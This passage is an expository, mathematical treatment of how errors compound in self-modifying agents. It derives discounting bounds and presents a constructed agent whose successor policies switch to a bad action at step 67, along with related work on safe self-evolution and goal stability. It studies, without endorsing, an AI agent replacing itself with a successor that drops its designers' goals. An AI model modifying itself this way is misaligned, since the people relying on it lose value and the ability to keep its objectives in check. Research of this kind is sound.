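- An ignorant agent has beliefs that are off by up to ε, meaning that it misjudges the probability of any set of next observations by at most that much.
- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is smaller than the correct factor γ*.

The last three agents optimise exactly, but with the wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting. Only the first has a bound that grows with time.

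### How discounting hides a later loss

Number the steps from 1. As in the short proof given earlier, let $\delta$ be the average loss from using the policy in control at step $t$ instead of the original one, in units of utility at step $t$. Valued from step 1, this loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. For an exact optimiser it must be 0, but for an ε-optimiser it can be as large as ε, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$. The loss also cannot exceed the maximum value, so

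$$\delta \le \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound doubles about every 6.6 steps and reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67. For γ = 0.99, it doubles about every 69 steps and reaches its maximum of 100 at step 918. The bound grows faster under heavier discounting because a later loss can be larger and still reduce the value at step 1 by no more than ε.

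The loss never exceeds ε if we measure it with the weights of step 1, as we did for regret under nearly consistent discounting. It looks large only if we restart the weights at step $t$.

The bound is on the average loss, so the loss after a particular history can be much larger. Suppose an unlikely first observation has probability 0.001, and after it the agent hands over to a policy that earns 0 instead of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, this lowers value at step 1 by only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, but if the observation occurs, the agent loses everything. (Tětek and colleagues give this example with the likely and unlikely observations swapped, which would make the expected loss far larger than ε.)

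### An agent that nearly reaches the bound

To show that the bound is almost as low as possible, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent with two actions, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0. Its policies form a chain where each selects the next. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first 66 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action.

Discounted to step 1, the utility lost from step 67 onwards is $0.9^{66} \times 10 = 0.0096$, so the first policy is within 0.01 of optimal. Discounted to step 50, the loss is 1.67, compared with a bound of 1.75, and at step 67 it is the full 10. In general, the loss in this construction is within a factor of γ of the bound.

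The agent acts perfectly for 66 steps and then fails completely. The exponential curve shows that failure getting closer, not the agent getting gradually worse at choosing actions. Returning to the first policy at step 67 would restart the chain and give another 66 good steps.

This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues say their results do not imply that every such agent would do this badly. They study the worst case to find out whether a formal guarantee is possible. The agent in their example makes exactly the mistakes that do the most harm later, which we would not expect of random errors.

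### Checking the agent only once

The theorem assumes that the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1, but not at later steps. In the example, the coming failure already lowers the value measured from step 2 by 0.0106, so the second policy would fail a requirement to be within 0.01 of optimal. If every policy in the chain had to meet this requirement when it took control, the loss would never exceed 0.01.

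Tětek and colleagues also claim that the guarantee stays the same over time for an agent that cannot modify itself. This holds only if the agent is within ε of optimal after every history. A fixed program that takes the good action for 66 steps and the bad one afterwards is also within 0.01 of optimal at step 1, but it fails at step 67. The danger specific to self-modification is that an agent that would have kept planning carefully can replace itself with one that does not.

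One remedy is to test every change before adopting it. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this, without discounting, for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The agent adopts a change only if tests show enough improvement on tasks it used to fail and little change on tasks it already handled. For example, suppose the agent handles 80% of tasks, and improvements on the other 20% raise its average reward across all tasks by 0.06. If results on the tasks it already handles change by at most 0.05 on average, the net gain is at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. The rule also subtracts a margin for errors in the tests.

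Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over successive changes. The chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of the failure chances for each change, so 100 rounds with a failure chance of 0.0005 each give at most 5%. The proof requires the tasks and the scoring to stay the same and the reference data to be refreshed after each change. The tests measure only how well the new agent does its tasks, not how well it will choose later changes. Cai and colleagues construct a first change that passes the tests but leaves the agent unable to produce another that qualifies.

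A small experiment suggests that harmful changes are common but often reversible. In *Gödel Agent* (2024), an agent that rewrites its own code made 100 attempts to improve its performance on maths problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 attempts but ended below its starting level in only 14. The agent could return to an earlier version when a change lowered its performance, whereas nothing in the 2020 model makes its agent do this.

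Experiments have not yet shown how errors grow over long sequences of changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 model among formal results for idealised agents and treats whether goals persist over long sequences of changes as an open question. The experiments it compares include one with 15 self-edits, one with two training cycles and one with 100 search iterations. Pu and colleagues warn that these units are not comparable. None of them corresponds directly to a time step in the 2020 model.

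Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent does not care about its own modifications, and dropping this assumption is another way to relax the model. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes goals that guide how the agent changes its other goals. Its argument for stability uses contraction, the property that made repeated updating of values converge. If each change to the goals were at most half as large as the one before, the total change would be at most twice the first change. This would limit drift, but the goals could still settle some distance from where they started.

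### Why errors in knowledge do not grow

A misaligned agent overestimates or underestimates the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, it overestimates the policy it chooses by this much and underestimates the best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2, out of a maximum total utility of 10. An agent can lose exactly this much if one action is always worth 1 and another 0.98, but its utility function assigns 0.99 to both and it always picks the second. Random errors do not necessarily make the loss much smaller. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the agent's utilities are randomly too high or too low, and its average loss is still a quarter of the maximum if it picks the worse action whenever two appear equal.

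Errors in belief compound within a single plan, because each predicted observation depends on the earlier ones. After $n$ steps, the predicted and true probabilities of a set of histories can differ by up to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the current step's utility is already settled, as it is in the paper's definition of value, the resulting loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

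For ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.65 out of 10 when γ is 0.9, but 99.5 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. A bound can therefore be too large to be useful even if it does not grow with time.

For an impatient agent, the worst case is a choice between two streams of utility. One gives 1 at each of the first $k$ steps and nothing afterwards, and the other gives nothing for $k$ steps and 1 at every later step. The agent is indifferent when $\gamma^k = 1/2$, which means $k = -1/\log_2\gamma$, so it may take the first stream. By the correct discount factor, it then loses about

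$$\frac{2(\gamma^*)^{-1/\log_2\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma^*}.$$

This is approximate because $k$ has to be a whole number. The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, although the proof includes it. The sign is needed for the loss to be 0 when an agent uses the correct discount factor. Omitting it would give that agent a loss of up to three times the maximum value. An agent that uses a factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99 can lose about 87 out of 100.

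None of these bounds depends on $t$, so the loss has the same bound at any later step as at the start. All three agents optimise exactly by their own standards, so the 2016 theorem applies to them, and their successors keep pursuing the same mistaken objective equally well. The ε-optimiser has no such guarantee for its successors.

If an agent has several kinds of error, changing its discount factor γ involves a tradeoff. A larger γ slows the growth of losses from poor optimisation, but it raises the bounds for errors in utility and belief.

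The constant bounds also assume that the errors stay below ε, which may not hold if the agent can change how it learns. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that make any change that raises their utility on the evidence they have. One example is a program that classifies points using a polynomial and raises the degree whenever this seems to help. If nothing limits the degree, the program can eventually choose among so many curves that a good fit to its data is little evidence that it will classify new points well.

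Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from finite data if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through self-modification has bounded complexity. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a limit. Their model has no discounting, so it gives no rate to compare with $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$.

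### Discount weights that fall more slowly

In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. They do not work out any alternatives, but we can extend their derivation to fixed-date weights $d_t = 1/t^2$. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ now counts as $\delta/t^2$ at step 1, where the weight is 1. If the agent is within ε of optimal at step 1, then

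$$\delta \le \varepsilon t^2.$$

The bound grows quadratically instead of exponentially. The maximum value also grows, reaching about $t$ at step $t$, so the share of value that the agent can lose is only about $\varepsilon t$.

| Weights | Maximum value at step $t$ | Step when total loss is possible, ε = 0.01 | Same, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^{t-1}$ | 10 | 67 | 111 |
| $0.99^{t-1}$ | 100 | 918 | 1,376 |
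| $1/t^2$ | about $t$ | 101 | 10,001 |

Quadratic weights can be less safe than constant discounting. When ε = 0.01, they allow a total loss much sooner than a constant factor of 0.99 does. But better optimisation helps much more with quadratic weights. Making ε a hundred times smaller protects the agent for about a hundred times as long, while under constant discounting it only adds a fixed number of steps.

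If the discount weights are positive, fixed by date and have a finite sum, the tail (the sum of the remaining weights) shrinks to 0 and so eventually falls to ε or below. From the first step where it does, an agent that has acted perfectly until then could earn nothing more and still be within ε of optimal at step 1. Replacing exponential discounting with another discount function of this kind therefore changes how soon a total loss becomes possible, but doesn't rule it out.

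Tětek and colleagues suggest studying a finite lifetime without discounting. All the weights are then 1, so the same derivation bounds the loss at every step by ε. But planning within 0.01 of optimal is much harder over a thousand equally weighted steps, and the bound doesn't apply after the last step.

### Whether the discounting expresses what the designer values

How much these losses matter depends on why the designer chose to discount. If the designer really values the future with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent that fails at step 67 loses 0.0096 out of 10, and preventing the failure would not be worth giving up even 0.01 at step 1.

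But the designer may have chosen 0.9 only because planning further ahead was too slow. If the correct factor is 0.99, the same failure loses $0.99^{66} \times 100 = 51.5$ out of 100 as seen from step 1, even though the agent's plan was within 0.01 of optimal by its own calculation. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount for practical reasons like this, in which case they consider the deterioration a serious problem.

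An agent may also discount for risk. If it has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching step 67, so the failure there adds little to the expected loss. But if that estimate is wrong and the true risk is 1% per step, the agent has about a 52% chance of surviving to step 67 and failing.

Even if the designer values the future less, people alive at step 67 may not agree. Tětek and colleagues measure losses from the point of view of future people who share the original utility function. For those people, the agent has lost all its remaining value, even though the loss was negligible by the designer's weights at step 1.
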